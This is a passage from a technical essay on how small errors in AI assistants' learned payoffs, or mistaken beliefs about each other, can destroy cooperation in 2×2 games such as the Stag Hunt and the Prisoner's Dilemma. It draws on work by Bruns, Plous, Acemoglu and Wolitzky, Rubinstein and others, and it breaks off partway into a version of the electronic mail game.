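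Which of these swaps are harmful depends on how a dilemma is defined. *Fairness over Equality* requires both players to have greed or both to have fear. In a win-win game, one swap can't give both players greed, but it can give one player fear when the other already has it. By that definition, the only swaps that create a dilemma are the 12 that add joint defection. The six that lead to a strict dilemma don't count as creating one, because both players already had fear before the swap.

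Judging only by whether a game becomes a dilemma would therefore be misleading. The broad definition does not identify when mutual cooperation becomes unstable. The strict definition does so in only 6 of 24 cases, because the other 18 end in a one-sided win or have no pure equilibrium.

### The seven strict dilemmas

Only seven of the 144 games are strict dilemmas. In a strict dilemma, both players prefer some other outcome to the only equilibrium. That outcome can't be in the same row as the equilibrium, because the column player would then gain by changing action alone. It can't be in the same column either, because the row player would then gain in the same way. It must be diagonally opposite, so we can call the equilibrium joint defection and the better outcome joint cooperation.

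Each player must then have R>P, because both prefer joint cooperation, and P>S, because joint defection is an equilibrium. With R>P>S fixed, there are four places for T:

- T>R>P>S, the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking
- R>T>P>S, the Stag Hunt ranking
- R>P>T>S, the Assurance ranking
- R>P>S>T, the Coordination ranking

Pairing these rankings gives 4 × 4 = 16 games. In all of them, joint defection is an equilibrium, and both players would prefer joint cooperation. An outcome in which only one player cooperates is never an equilibrium, because that player would gain by defecting too. A game is therefore a strict dilemma unless joint cooperation is also an equilibrium, which requires R > T for both players. This holds in the 3 × 3 = 9 games where neither player has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, so the other 7 are strict dilemmas.

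The seven games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and six games in which one player has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking and the other has the ranking from the Stag Hunt, Assurance or Coordination. Each of these three pairings gives two games because either player can have the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the two Stag Hunt pairings, both players end up with 2. In the other four games, the player with the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking gets 2 and the other gets 3, when joint cooperation would have given them 3 and 4 respectively.

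Bruns counts four asymmetric relatives of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for five games in total. But his table of all 144 games also includes the two games that pair the Prisoner's Dilemma with Coordination, and these have the same problem. In each, the only equilibrium gives one player 3 and the other 2, while another outcome gives them 4 and 3.

Each of the six asymmetric strict dilemmas is one high swap from a win-win game. The Prisoner's Dilemma is two swaps away, because both players' rankings have to change. The six single swaps start from five games. One is the Stag Hunt, where the swap can be in either player's ranking. In the other four, one player has the Stag Hunt ranking and the other has the Assurance or Coordination ranking.

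All five of these games already had joint defection as a second equilibrium. They had to, because the swap exchanges R and T without changing the order of P and S, so it can't affect whether joint defection is an equilibrium. The swap removes joint cooperation as an equilibrium, which leaves joint defection as the only one.

A win-win game with only one equilibrium therefore can't become a strict dilemma in a single swap. Concord is three swaps away from the nearest strict dilemma, because both players must come to prefer joint defection to cooperating alone, and one of them must also rank T above R. A single high swap still destroys mutual cooperation in Concord, but the result is a one-sided win.

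### Perlo-Freeman's cooperate-defect games

The best-known rankings are also the most exposed to these swaps. Bruns describes a set of 36 games that Perlo-Freeman called "cooperate-defect" games in 2006. They combine six rankings: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt, Concord, Harmony and Deadlock. In all six, a player does better if the other cooperates, whatever the player itself does (R>S and T>P).

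Perlo-Freeman calls a player with the Stag Hunt ranking a Deterrer, who cooperates with cooperators but defects against defectors. A player with the Concord ranking is an Appeaser, who cooperates with both. The table shows the equilibrium payoffs for the four rankings other than Harmony and Deadlock, with the row player's payoff first.

| Row player's ranking | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Concord |
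|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 2, 2 | 4, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| **Chicken** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 or 2, 4 | none | 4, 2 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 2, 2 | none | 4, 4 or 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Concord** | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

In each of the four win-win games in the bottom right corner, a high swap by either player destroys the win-win equilibrium, so there are eight such swaps. Each one changes a player's ranking from Stag Hunt to Prisoner's Dilemma, or from Concord to Chicken. If both players start with the Stag Hunt ranking, either player's swap leaves both with 2. If both start with Concord, the player who swaps gets 4 and the other gets 2. In the other two games, a Deterrer has the Stag Hunt ranking and an Appeaser has the Concord ranking. If the Deterrer swaps, it exploits the Appeaser, and if the Appeaser swaps, there is no pure equilibrium.

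Bruns uses the map to ask what happens when the rules that support cooperation weaken, for instance because violations become harder to detect. He says the Stag Hunt could "decay" into the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Concord into Chicken. Each of these changes takes two high swaps, one in each player's payoffs, and the table shows what happens after only the first.

In the Stag Hunt, the first swap takes both players from a possible 4, 4 to 2, 2, and the second leaves them there. In Concord, the first swap gives one player 4 and the other 2, and the second makes them compete for the 4. The first swap ends mutual cooperation in both games, so anyone who waited for both players' incentives to deteriorate would notice the problem too late.

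Whether a player has fear often depends on how bad joint defection is. In Bruns's example of a shared pasture, each herder may prefer joint overgrazing to holding back alone if the overgrazed land still feeds some animals. If the pasture would collapse completely, holding back alone may be better. A herder who becomes greedy can create a strict dilemma for everyone in the first case, but in the second the others may keep holding back while the greedy herder profits.

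### Why one in nine is not a probability

The 24 harmful high swaps are one ninth of the 216, and the six that lead to a strict dilemma are one thirty-sixth. These fractions weight every win-win game and every swap equally. Bruns notes that random payoffs would produce all 144 games in equal proportions, but that how often each occurs in practice is an empirical question. Errors in an AI agent's preferences may also be spread unevenly, and a swap is more likely when two payoffs are close together.

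The fraction of swaps that destroy cooperation can change a lot if only some games are plausible. In the four win-win games in the table above, 8 of the 24 possible swaps destroy the win-win equilibrium, which is one third instead of one ninth. The fraction is also one third in the original workshop game, where both harmful swaps lead to a strict dilemma.

Research on climate negotiations gives a figure in between. DeCanio and Fremstad, whose 2013 study Bruns discusses, identified 25 games that could describe two parties deciding whether to cut pollution. The games combine the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt, Concord and Harmony rankings. Nine of the 25 are win-win games, and 12 of the 54 swaps in those nine, or 22%, destroy the win-win equilibrium. The one-in-nine figure is lower because it includes Assurance, Coordination and Peace, which don't occur in this set and are all safe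 from a high swap.

Some changes to a game are deliberate. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019) models agents that alter their game one step at a time. Each agent prefers games with a single pure equilibrium that gives it the highest possible payoff. Win-win games make up a quarter of the games in the model but half of those where this process ends, so self-interested choices can favour mutual benefit.

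However, half of the end points are not win-win games, and the agents' preferences explain why. A one-sided win has a single equilibrium that gives the winner its best outcome, so a selfish winner has no objection to it. Bruns warns that someone might create such a situation in bad faith. If people can influence what either side's agent values, the 12 swaps that lead to a one-sided win could be more common than their share of the count suggests.

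Real errors may also be larger than a single swap. *TMGBench* used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to turn each of the 144 games into short stories, which people then reviewed. In one story that is meant to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, Sarah owns a small coffee shop and Mark owns a large chain. Lowering prices is Sarah's dominant action in the game's matrix. But in the story's list of her preferences, she would rather keep her prices steady if Mark doesn't expand, so she has no dominant action and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. The list exchanges her worst outcome with her second-best, which takes three swaps on the map, so a count of single swaps doesn't include errors like this one.

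## How large must a payoff error be to cause a swap?

The size of the error needed to cause a swap depends on how far apart the payoffs are, so we need amounts as well as ranks. From here on, the numbers in the workshop matrix are amounts, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 for each user. Each assistant acts on learned estimates of its user's four payoffs.

The most important quantity is the margin, R minus T, which is how much a player loses by defecting while the other cooperates. In the workshop, the margin is 1 for both players.

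### The half-margin result

Mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium if every learned payoff is within half the margin of its true value. To prove this, suppose that no learned payoff is off by more than e. The worst case for cooperation is a learned R that is too low by e and a learned T that is too high by e. The learned margin is then

(R − e) − (T + e) = (R − T) − 2e.

If e is at most half of R − T for both players, neither expects to gain by defecting alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

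In the workshop, the limit is 0.5. An assistant that values joint disclosure at 3.6 and hiding alone at 3.4 still discloses to a partner that discloses, but it hides if it has learned 3.4 and 3.6 instead. The limit can't be higher, because two errors of slightly more than 0.5 in opposite directions would put T above R.

Errors in a player's payoffs affect only that player's margin, so cooperation is most vulnerable to errors in the payoffs of the player with the smaller margin. If the renter's margin is 5 and the owner's is 0.2, an error of just over 0.1 in each of the owner's two payoffs is enough to end mutual cooperation, however much the renter values it.

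The same reasoning applies to joint hiding, with P − S in place of R − T. If every error is smaller than half the smaller of these two gaps, the assistant's best response to each action stays the same. When this is true of both assistants, the game's pure equilibria also stay the same.

More generally, a strict pure equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching alone, survives any sufficiently small change in payoffs, as *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) proves. The factor of two appears in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022): if payoffs change by at most ε, the difference between two actions' payoffs changes by at most 2ε. That paper lists several possible sources of such errors, including preferences that fluctuate and payoffs that a system has learned by approximation.

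The result depends on a payoff gap between cooperation and the next best action. If the assistants could choose any degree of disclosure from 0% to 100%, disclosing 99.9% might be worth almost as much as disclosing everything, and a tiny error would make it look better. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) proves that in games with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can eliminate any given equilibrium. The practical damage could still be slight, because the new equilibrium might be at 99.9% disclosure, whereas an assistant with only two actions can't deviate slightly.

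The half-margin result is also cautious, since errors in R and T can cancel out. Suppose the owner's assistant underestimates by 50 how much its user benefits when the other side discloses. It values joint disclosure (R) at −46 and hiding alone (T) at −47, while P and S stay at 2 and 1. Its ranking is now P>S>R>T, four swaps from the correct one, but its margin is still 1 and the equilibria haven't changed. Overestimating T alone by 1.01 causes only one swap, but mutual cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium.

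### Random errors in the workshop

We usually can't guarantee that an AI agent's errors stay below a fixed limit. Suppose instead that each learned payoff has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An assistant "flips" if its learned T is higher than its learned R.

The difference between two independent normal errors has a standard deviation of σ√2. The learned margin is therefore normally distributed around 1 with that standard deviation, and the probability that it is negative is

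q = Φ(−1 / (σ√2)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The two assistants' errors are independent, so the probability that at least one of them flips is 1 − (1 − q)².

| Standard deviation of each error | A given assistant flips | At least one flips | Both flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23% | 0.5% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 15% | 0.6% |
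| 1 | 24% | 42% | 5.7% |

Doubling the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.5 makes a failure about 32 times as likely, but doubling it again, to 1, less than triples the risk. Only the ratio of σ to the margin matters, so the same percentages apply to a margin of 100 and standard deviations of 25, 50 and 100. To keep the risk that either assistant flips below 1%, σ must be less than about 27% of the margin. If the errors are so large that the learned margin is almost equally likely to be positive or negative, the risk approaches 75%.

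These figures also show that the half-margin guarantee is conservative. When σ is 0.5, all four relevant payoffs (R and T for each assistant) are within 0.5 of their true values only 22% of the time, but joint disclosure remains an equilibrium 85% of the time.

Assuming that errors are independent may overstate the risk of a swap. R and T both include whatever the user gains from the other side's disclosure, so a mistake about that gain shifts the estimates of both in the same direction. If the errors in an assistant's R and T have a correlation of 0.5, the risk at σ = 0.5 falls from 15% to 4.5%.

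The assumption that errors average zero may be too optimistic. Suppose training teaches both assistants to overvalue a bargaining edge, so that their learned T is on average 0.5 too high. The expected margin is then only 0.5, and at σ = 0.5 the risk rises to 42%, the same as it would be with no bias and σ = 1.

The outcome that replaces joint disclosure depends on the learned values of P and S, which also have errors. When exactly one assistant flips and σ is 0.5, joint hiding is the only equilibrium in 85% of cases. In 8%, the assistant that didn't flip would rather disclose alone than have both hide, so the other gets a one-sided win. The remaining 7% have no pure equilibrium. At σ = 1, these shares are 58%, 24% and 18%, so larger errors make failure more common and the kind of failure harder to predict.

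### When both assistants share an error

The two assistants may be copies of one model. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* predicts that many AI agents will run the same code and notes that neural networks often share learned parameters. If the assistants' errors are identical, either both flip or neither does, so the probability that cooperation fails is q instead of 1 − (1 − q)².

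| Standard deviation of each error | Independent errors: at least one flips | Shared errors: both flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 42% | 24% |

In the workshop, the assistants do better when they share an error. Sharing makes failure about half as likely when errors are small, and a second flip adds no further harm because one is normally enough to make both assistants hide.

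The comparison is less clear if the deal collapses when both assistants hide, as in the Concord version of the example. If only one assistant flips, one side wins and the deal still goes through. If both flip, they are playing Chicken and may both hide. A shared error makes trouble rarer but adds a risk of the worst outcome for both.

Whether assistants share the same error also matters across many negotiations. Suppose 1,000 pairs of assistants negotiate workshop rentals and σ is 0.5. If their errors are independent, about 150 pairs lose joint disclosure as an equilibrium. If all 2,000 assistants have the same error, the expected number falls to about 79, but there is an 8% chance that every pair loses it and a 92% chance that none does.

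Real assistants probably have both kinds of error. Training could make every copy overvalue secrecy, while a misunderstanding in one user's interview would affect only that user's assistant. Shared errors should be easier to find before release, since they would appear in any copy of the model.

### Does a tiny gain end cooperation?

A good objection to treating every swap as a serious change is that the expected gain from abandoning cooperation may be tiny. Suppose the owner's assistant has learned payoffs of 3.49 for joint disclosure and 3.51 for hiding alone. It now ranks the outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it expects to gain only 0.02 by hiding. When every error is at most e, this gain can't exceed 2e minus the margin, so it is small when 2e is only slightly larger than the margin.

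In game theory, an ε-equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own action. If the renter's assistant has the correct payoffs, joint disclosure is a 0.02-equilibrium. The payoff rankings alone don't show how close it is to an exact equilibrium.

*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives a reason to care about near-equilibria by interpreting ε as the inaccuracy of the model. Someone who writes down a payoff of 10 should allow for the possibility that it is really 10.001. By this standard, an equilibrium prediction succeeds if ε is small, whether or not people's play looks like an equilibrium. The book's example is ultimatum bargaining, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Fudenberg and Levine calculated in 1997 that players in experiments with this game lost an average of $0.99 per game, out of $10 at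 stake, by not choosing their best response.

*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) shows that if payoffs change by at most ε, any equilibrium of the changed game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the original. This limits how much a player loses by acting on the wrong payoffs, but it is little help here because errors of 0.51 give a limit of 1.02, which is more than the whole margin.

But an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff will take a gain of 0.02 as readily as a gain of 2. The resulting loss can be much larger than the gain. Once the owner's assistant hides, the renter's does too, and the owner's assistant gets 2 instead of the 3.49 it expected from joint disclosure. The size of ε measures the temptation to make the first move, but the damage depends on how the other player responds.

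The damage can be just as large when the other player doesn't retaliate. In the Concord version, the renter's assistant keeps disclosing, so the owner's assistant gains 0.02 by its own estimate while the renter's assistant's payoff drops from 4 to 2.

The objection is more convincing if both assistants flip in the Concord version. Chicken has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, and each cooperates with probability

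(S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)).

With S − P equal to 1 and T − R equal to 0.02, each assistant discloses 98% of the time, so both disclose in 96% of negotiations. Cooperation declines gradually as the error grows, provided that the assistants settle on this equilibrium rather than on one of the two one-sided equilibria. Identical copies might well do so if they cannot decide which of them should give in.

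The reply also assumes that agents detect and act on tiny differences. Economists often model choices using quantal response, in which better actions are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. If the other assistant is certain to disclose, the probability of hiding is 1 / (1 + exp(λm)), where m is the learned margin and λ measures how precisely the agent optimises. At λ = 10, an assistant with a margin of 0.02 hides 45% of the time, and one with a margin of −0.02 hides 55% of the time. Crossing the boundary changes this agent's behaviour only slightly, but the agent was already unreliable. At λ = 1,000, the same change in margin takes an agent from almost never hiding to almost always hiding.

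Learning can make up for a lack of precision, so a small gain can have its full effect if the agents keep adapting for long enough. In replicator dynamics, the model of a changing population mentioned earlier, an action spreads at a rate proportional to its advantage over the average. If everyone in the population has the flipped payoffs and 1% hide at first, the share that hides takes about 12 times as long to reach half when the gain from being the only one to hide is 0.02 as when it is 1. The delay is much smaller than the fiftyfold difference in the gain suggests because hiding becomes more attractive as others start to hide.

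An experiment in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* shows how much players can lose by acting on tiny payoff errors. The researchers generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions, in which all players receive the same payoff. They looked for the best strategy for all players to share, and in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on size, that strategy involved choosing at random. For those games, they calculated the most harmful infinitesimal change in payoffs and let every player switch to a best response at the same time. The average payoff fell by between 56% and 90%.

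These games are a worst case because players who choose at random are indifferent between their actions. They have no margin, so any error can change what they choose. An infinitesimal error does not affect joint disclosure in the workshop, where the margin is 1. The experiment is relevant once the learned margin has shrunk to almost nothing.

Human behaviour doesn't follow the boundaries of equilibria closely. In *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026) had each participant play all 78 games, in both roles where they differed, without learning what the other players chose. They then checked whether people behaved similarly in neighbouring games.

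In three of their games, the row player has the Coordination ranking, and joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria. The column player cooperated 50% of the time with the Stag Hunt ranking. A middle swap turned that ranking into Assurance, and cooperation stayed at 50%. A low swap then turned Assurance into Coordination, and cooperation rose to 85%. The low swap didn't change the equilibria, but cooperating alone was no longer the column player's worst outcome.

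Moore and colleagues also found that games resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma formed a separate group, because many participants preferred fair and efficient outcomes to the choices they would have reached by strategic reasoning. People evidently don't always maximise their own payoffs. But all payoffs in the experiment were whole numbers from 1 to 4, so the smallest possible gain was 1, and the experiment didn't test whether people would give up cooperation for 0.02.

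### What the ranking leaves out

Payoff sizes matter even when an agent has learned the correct ranking. In the earlier Stag Hunt examples, they changed how confident a player must be before cooperating, and they can have just as large an effect in Chicken. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, each player in the random equilibrium cooperates half the time, so both cooperate in a quarter of games and the average payoff is 2.5. If joint defection is worth −100 instead of 1, the ranking stays the same, but each player cooperates 99% of the time and the average payoff rises to 2.99, almost as good as the 3 from certain cooperation.

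Goforth and Robinson, whose map compares games by their payoff rankings, tested this kind of variation across all twelve symmetric games in *Effective choice in all the symmetric 2 × 2 games* (2012). They compared strategies that use only the order of payoffs, strategies that use their sizes, and strategies that ignore payoffs and respond to the other player's previous choices. A strategy's success depended on the actual payoffs and was seldom consistent within a class such as Chicken. They also designed a strategy that combines payoffs with previous choices, and it produced efficient outcomes in every symmetric game when both players used it.

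The ranking doesn't show how much is at stake in a dilemma either. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where joint cooperation is worth 3 to each player, joint defection could be worth 1.01 or 2.99. When both players defect instead of cooperating, each loses 1.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

It also doesn't show whether 2R exceeds T + S. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. But if T rises from 4 to 5.5, players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.25 each, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

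This problem can't arise in a win-win game, where R is larger than both T and S. It also can't arise immediately after a harmful swap, because it requires T to exceed R by more than R exceeds S. In the earlier example, T exceeds R by only 0.02, while R exceeds S by 2.49. Small errors therefore create games in which steady cooperation is still the best arrangement by the flipped agent's own estimates but isn't stable in a single round.

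Several researchers have drawn maps of games that keep some information about the size of payoff differences. Huertas-Rosero's *A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games* subtracts the average from a player's four payoffs and rescales them, which places every symmetric game on the surface of a sphere. Ties between payoffs divide the surface into 24 equal triangles, one for each possible ranking. The Prisoner's Dilemma fills two of them, or one twelfth of the sphere, because the names of the two actions can be exchanged.

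The farther a game is from the nearest edge on this sphere, the larger the change, relative to the spread of its payoffs, that its ranking can withstand. The workshop game is about 18 degrees from the edge where R equals T, while a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 100, 99, 2 and 1 is only 0.4 degrees from it. Because both players have the same payoffs, crossing an edge changes both rankings at once, so the sphere represents errors that the players share.

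*The phase space of symmetric 2x2 games* (Falmagne, 2026) plots the symmetric games on a plane and adds the boundaries where the equilibria, cautious strategies and best total outcome change. The plot shows which of these properties can change while the payoff ranking stays the same and which change only when the ranking does.

*Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) argues that ordering the payoffs is too crude a method for bigger games. It draws each game as a network of strategies, with arrows towards the strategies that players prefer, and maps the games by comparing their networks. Versions of the war game Blotto with payoff tables from 20 × 20 to 1,000 × 1,000 end up close together on the map because they share the same structure.

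*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* defines a distance between games, including asymmetric ones. It describes each player by an angle that depends only on R − T and S − P, the two differences that determine the player's best responses. The distance combines the differences in each player's angle between the two games. In the workshop, R − T is 1 and S − P is −1, which puts each player 45 degrees from the boundary where R equals T. Reducing one player's R − T to 0.01 would put that player only 0.6 degrees from the boundary.

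The sphere and the angles can give very different distances to the boundary. The Stag Hunt with payoffs of 100, 99, 2 and 1 is close to the boundary on the sphere, but by the angles it is as far away as the workshop game, because R − T and S − P are the same in both. If an agent's errors have a fixed size, the angles are the better guide, since both games tolerate errors of up to 0.5. If its errors grow with the payoffs, at about 1% of each, the sphere is better, because a 1% error is harmless in the workshop game but could reverse the order of 100 and 99.

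Like the classes based on best responses, these distances don't measure how well the players do. With ranks as payoffs, each player's angle differs by 180 degrees between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Concord, so the two games are as far apart as possible if "cooperate" keeps its meaning. The distance falls to zero if the players may rename their actions. The angles can therefore show how close an agent is to changing its action, but the payoffs are needed to tell whether the change makes anyone worse off.

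## Can a mistaken belief about the other agent do the same damage?

An assistant that has learned its user's payoffs perfectly may still hide because it expects the other assistant to hide. In a Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better choice only if the other player is likely enough to cooperate, and the sizes of the payoffs determine how likely that must be.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate with probability p, whatever the player itself does. Cooperating then brings pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting brings pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is better when

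p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what the player can expect to lose by defecting against a cooperator, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by cooperating with a defector. Solving for p gives

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

We can call the right-hand side the confidence threshold. In the workshop it is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. If hiding alone is worth 3.5 to each user instead of 3, the threshold rises to two thirds, and at 3.9 it is about 0.91. All three games have the ranking R>T>P>S.

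*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) illustrates a high threshold with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Declining costs nothing, so you should accept only if you are more than 90% sure the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

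Talking helps even less in the workshop. Each assistant gains from the other's disclosure whether it also discloses (4 instead of 1) or hides (3 instead of 2). An assistant that plans to hide therefore has a reason to promise disclosure, just as an honest one does.

The threshold also fits the experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which column players cooperated much more often under the Coordination ranking than under the Stag Hunt or Assurance ranking. With that experiment's payoffs, the threshold is 0.25 for Coordination and 0.5 for the other two.

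### Suspecting a Prisoner's Dilemma player

An assistant may suspect that the other has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking and will hide whatever happens. If it assigns this a probability of s, the chance that the other discloses is at most 1 − s. Disclosing can't pay if s is above

(R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

| Value of hiding alone (T) | Confidence threshold | Suspicion above which disclosing can't pay |
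|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 3.9 | 91% | 9% |
| 3.99 | 99% | 1% |

The last column falls to zero as T approaches R, where the swap happens. A payoff error too small to cause a swap can therefore still end cooperation, because even a slight suspicion of the other agent may then be enough to make the assistant stop cooperating.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use this model to explain conflict between states. Each player is either normal, with Stag Hunt preferences, or bad, and a bad player always takes the hostile action. If either player suspects strongly enough that the other is bad, both players take the hostile action in the only equilibrium, even when both are normal.

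One player's suspicion can be enough to make both hide, because the other can anticipate its effect. Suppose the renter's assistant is 60% sure that the owner's has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, so it hides. The owner's assistant may trust the renter's completely, but if it knows about the suspicion, it expects the renter's to hide and hides too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that both players know how suspicious each of them is. Without that assumption, the owner's assistant might disclose and get 1 while the renter's gets 3.

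An accurate suspicion can do the same damage. Suppose T is 3.9 and 10% of assistants really do have the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking. An assistant that has the Stag Hunt ranking and knows this figure should hide, so every pair hides, although in 81% of pairs both assistants would have preferred joint disclosure.

Andrew Kydd, who formalised this model, concluded that conflicts between two well-meaning players are probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. In the workshop, that proportion depends on the margin. With T at 3, suspicion ends cooperation only when it exceeds 50%. If that suspicion is accurate, fewer than a quarter of the pairs that fail consist of two Stag Hunt players.

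Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider a version in which one player moves first. If the owner's assistant can see the renter's assistant's move, a renter's assistant that hides can expect the other to hide too, so hiding brings 2 and never T. Disclosing brings 4 if the owner's assistant has the Stag Hunt ranking and 1 if it doesn't. The renter's assistant should therefore disclose if it thinks the chance that the other has the Stag Hunt ranking is at least one-third, even when T is 3.9. But this version adds the risk that the owner's assistant might mistake disclosure for hiding and hide in response.

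### When both players misjudge each other

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, argued that the nuclear arms race was better described as a "perceptual dilemma" than as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is how many scholars treated it during the Cold War. In a perceptual dilemma, both sides most want mutual disarmament, but each believes the other most wants to be the only one armed. Both sides therefore have the preferences of Stag Hunt players, but each believes the other has those of a Prisoner's Dilemma player.

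Plous drew on a survey of the United States Senate, answers from people standing in for Soviet political elites, and public declarations by both governments. The evidence about Soviet preferences was therefore indirect. Politicians on either side might also have overstated their desire for disarmament.

In the workshop, each assistant in a perceptual dilemma believes it is playing the asymmetric game on the path between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The only equilibrium of that game is joint hiding, so both hide, and each sees the other do what it expected. Neither has a reason to change its mind, because a suspicious Stag Hunt player would hide just as a Prisoner's Dilemma player would.

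Both users get 2 instead of 4, the same immediate damage as when one assistant really has the wrong ranking. But joint disclosure is still an equilibrium of the true game, so correcting the beliefs would make it possible again. An experiment by Plous (1987) supports this distinction. A strategy of maintaining the status quo kept participants competitive in both the perceptual dilemma and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a strategy of disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma.

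Hypergame theory provides a general way to describe players who perceive different games. Trencsenyi (2025), in *Hypergame Rationalisability*, credits the idea to Bennett and distinguishes three levels:

- At level 0, everyone knows the true game.
- At level 1, each player has its own version of the game and assumes that the others share its preferences.
- At level 2, each player also has beliefs about how each of the others sees the game.

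The perceptual dilemma belongs to level 2 because each player thinks the other's ranking differs from its own. Level 1 can produce the opposite mistake. If a Stag Hunt assistant meets a Prisoner's Dilemma assistant and each assumes the other shares its ranking, the first may disclose while the second hides.

Trencsenyi defines two kinds of equilibrium for these situations. In a strong hypergame equilibrium, the players' actions form an equilibrium in every player's version of the game. In a weak one, each player's action only has to belong to some equilibrium of that player's own version. Joint hiding is a strong equilibrium of the perceptual dilemma, but joint disclosure is not an equilibrium of either kind.

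Suppose instead that only the renter's assistant is mistaken. Joint hiding is still a strong equilibrium, but there is also a weak one in which the renter's assistant hides and the owner's discloses. Each assistant's action makes sense in the game it believes it is playing, but the outcome is not what the owner's assistant expects.

Trencsenyi's computer program works backwards from an outcome to the beliefs that could explain it. This can show that an apparently irrational choice has a rational explanation. But many beliefs can explain joint hiding, so choosing among them takes evidence like the evidence Plous collected. The versions of the game also contain no probabilities, so they can represent an assistant that is certain the other has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, but not one that thinks there is a 9% chance that it does.

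### Beliefs about altruism

A selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma defects whatever it believes about the other player, because defecting is dominant. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* by Hashidate (2026) shows how beliefs can matter to a partly altruistic player. In its model, each player values its own payoff plus α times the other player's, and only that player knows its α.

One of Hashidate's examples has T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2. For a player with an α of 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and defecting alone is worth 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Mutual defection is worth 0, and cooperating alone is worth −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1. This player has the Stag Hunt ranking and a confidence threshold of two thirds.

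More altruistic players need less confidence that the other will cooperate. A player that is certain the other will defect cooperates only if its α is at least 1, while one that is certain the other will cooperate needs an α of only one third. If every α between one third and 1 is equally likely, there are two equilibria in which both players follow the same rule: one where everyone expects cooperation and cooperates, and one where everyone expects defection and defects. In both equilibria, the players have the same payoffs and the same accurate information about how altruistic people are.

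This can happen when P − S is larger than T − R, so that the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit. When the temptation is larger, moderate altruism can instead produce the Chicken ranking, in which players become less willing to cooperate as they grow more confident that the other will. Hashidate's example of this kind, with T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, has only one such equilibrium, in which about 57% of players cooperate.

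Hashidate concludes that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other. The first example supports a weaker conclusion, because no belief would make a player with an α below one third cooperate, and because the equilibrium in which everyone defects is unstable. If players expect 1% of others to cooperate, about 1.5% will want to, and if beliefs keep adjusting to behaviour, cooperation grows until it is universal.

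Hashidate also considers players who don't fully trust their beliefs and guard against the possibility that others are less altruistic than they seem. In the example with T = 10, a player's best estimate is a 64% chance that the other's α is above a benchmark of 0.43. Mild doubt lowers this to 57%, and stronger doubt to 36%. Hashidate treats cooperation as no longer viable below 50%, so doubt can end cooperation even when the original estimate was correct. This result is less convincing than the one about two equilibria because this part of the model ignores how the other player would respond, which Hashidate acknowledges is an approximation.

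### The electronic mail game

Two assistants can both have the Stag Hunt ranking, and both know that they share it, yet still fail to cooperate because neither is sure what the other knows. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) demonstrates this with two players who face one of two coordination games. Only one player learns which game it is. Even if they exchange many confirmations, they may behave very differently from players with common knowledge of the game, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

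In a workshop version of the argument, the renter's assistant certainly has the Stag Hunt ranking. The owner's assistant is equally likely to have the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, and only it knows which. If it has the Stag Hunt ranking, its system automatically sends a message saying so. The renter's system automatically confirms receipt, the owner's system confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, which ends the exchange.

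1. If the owner's assistant has the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, it hides.
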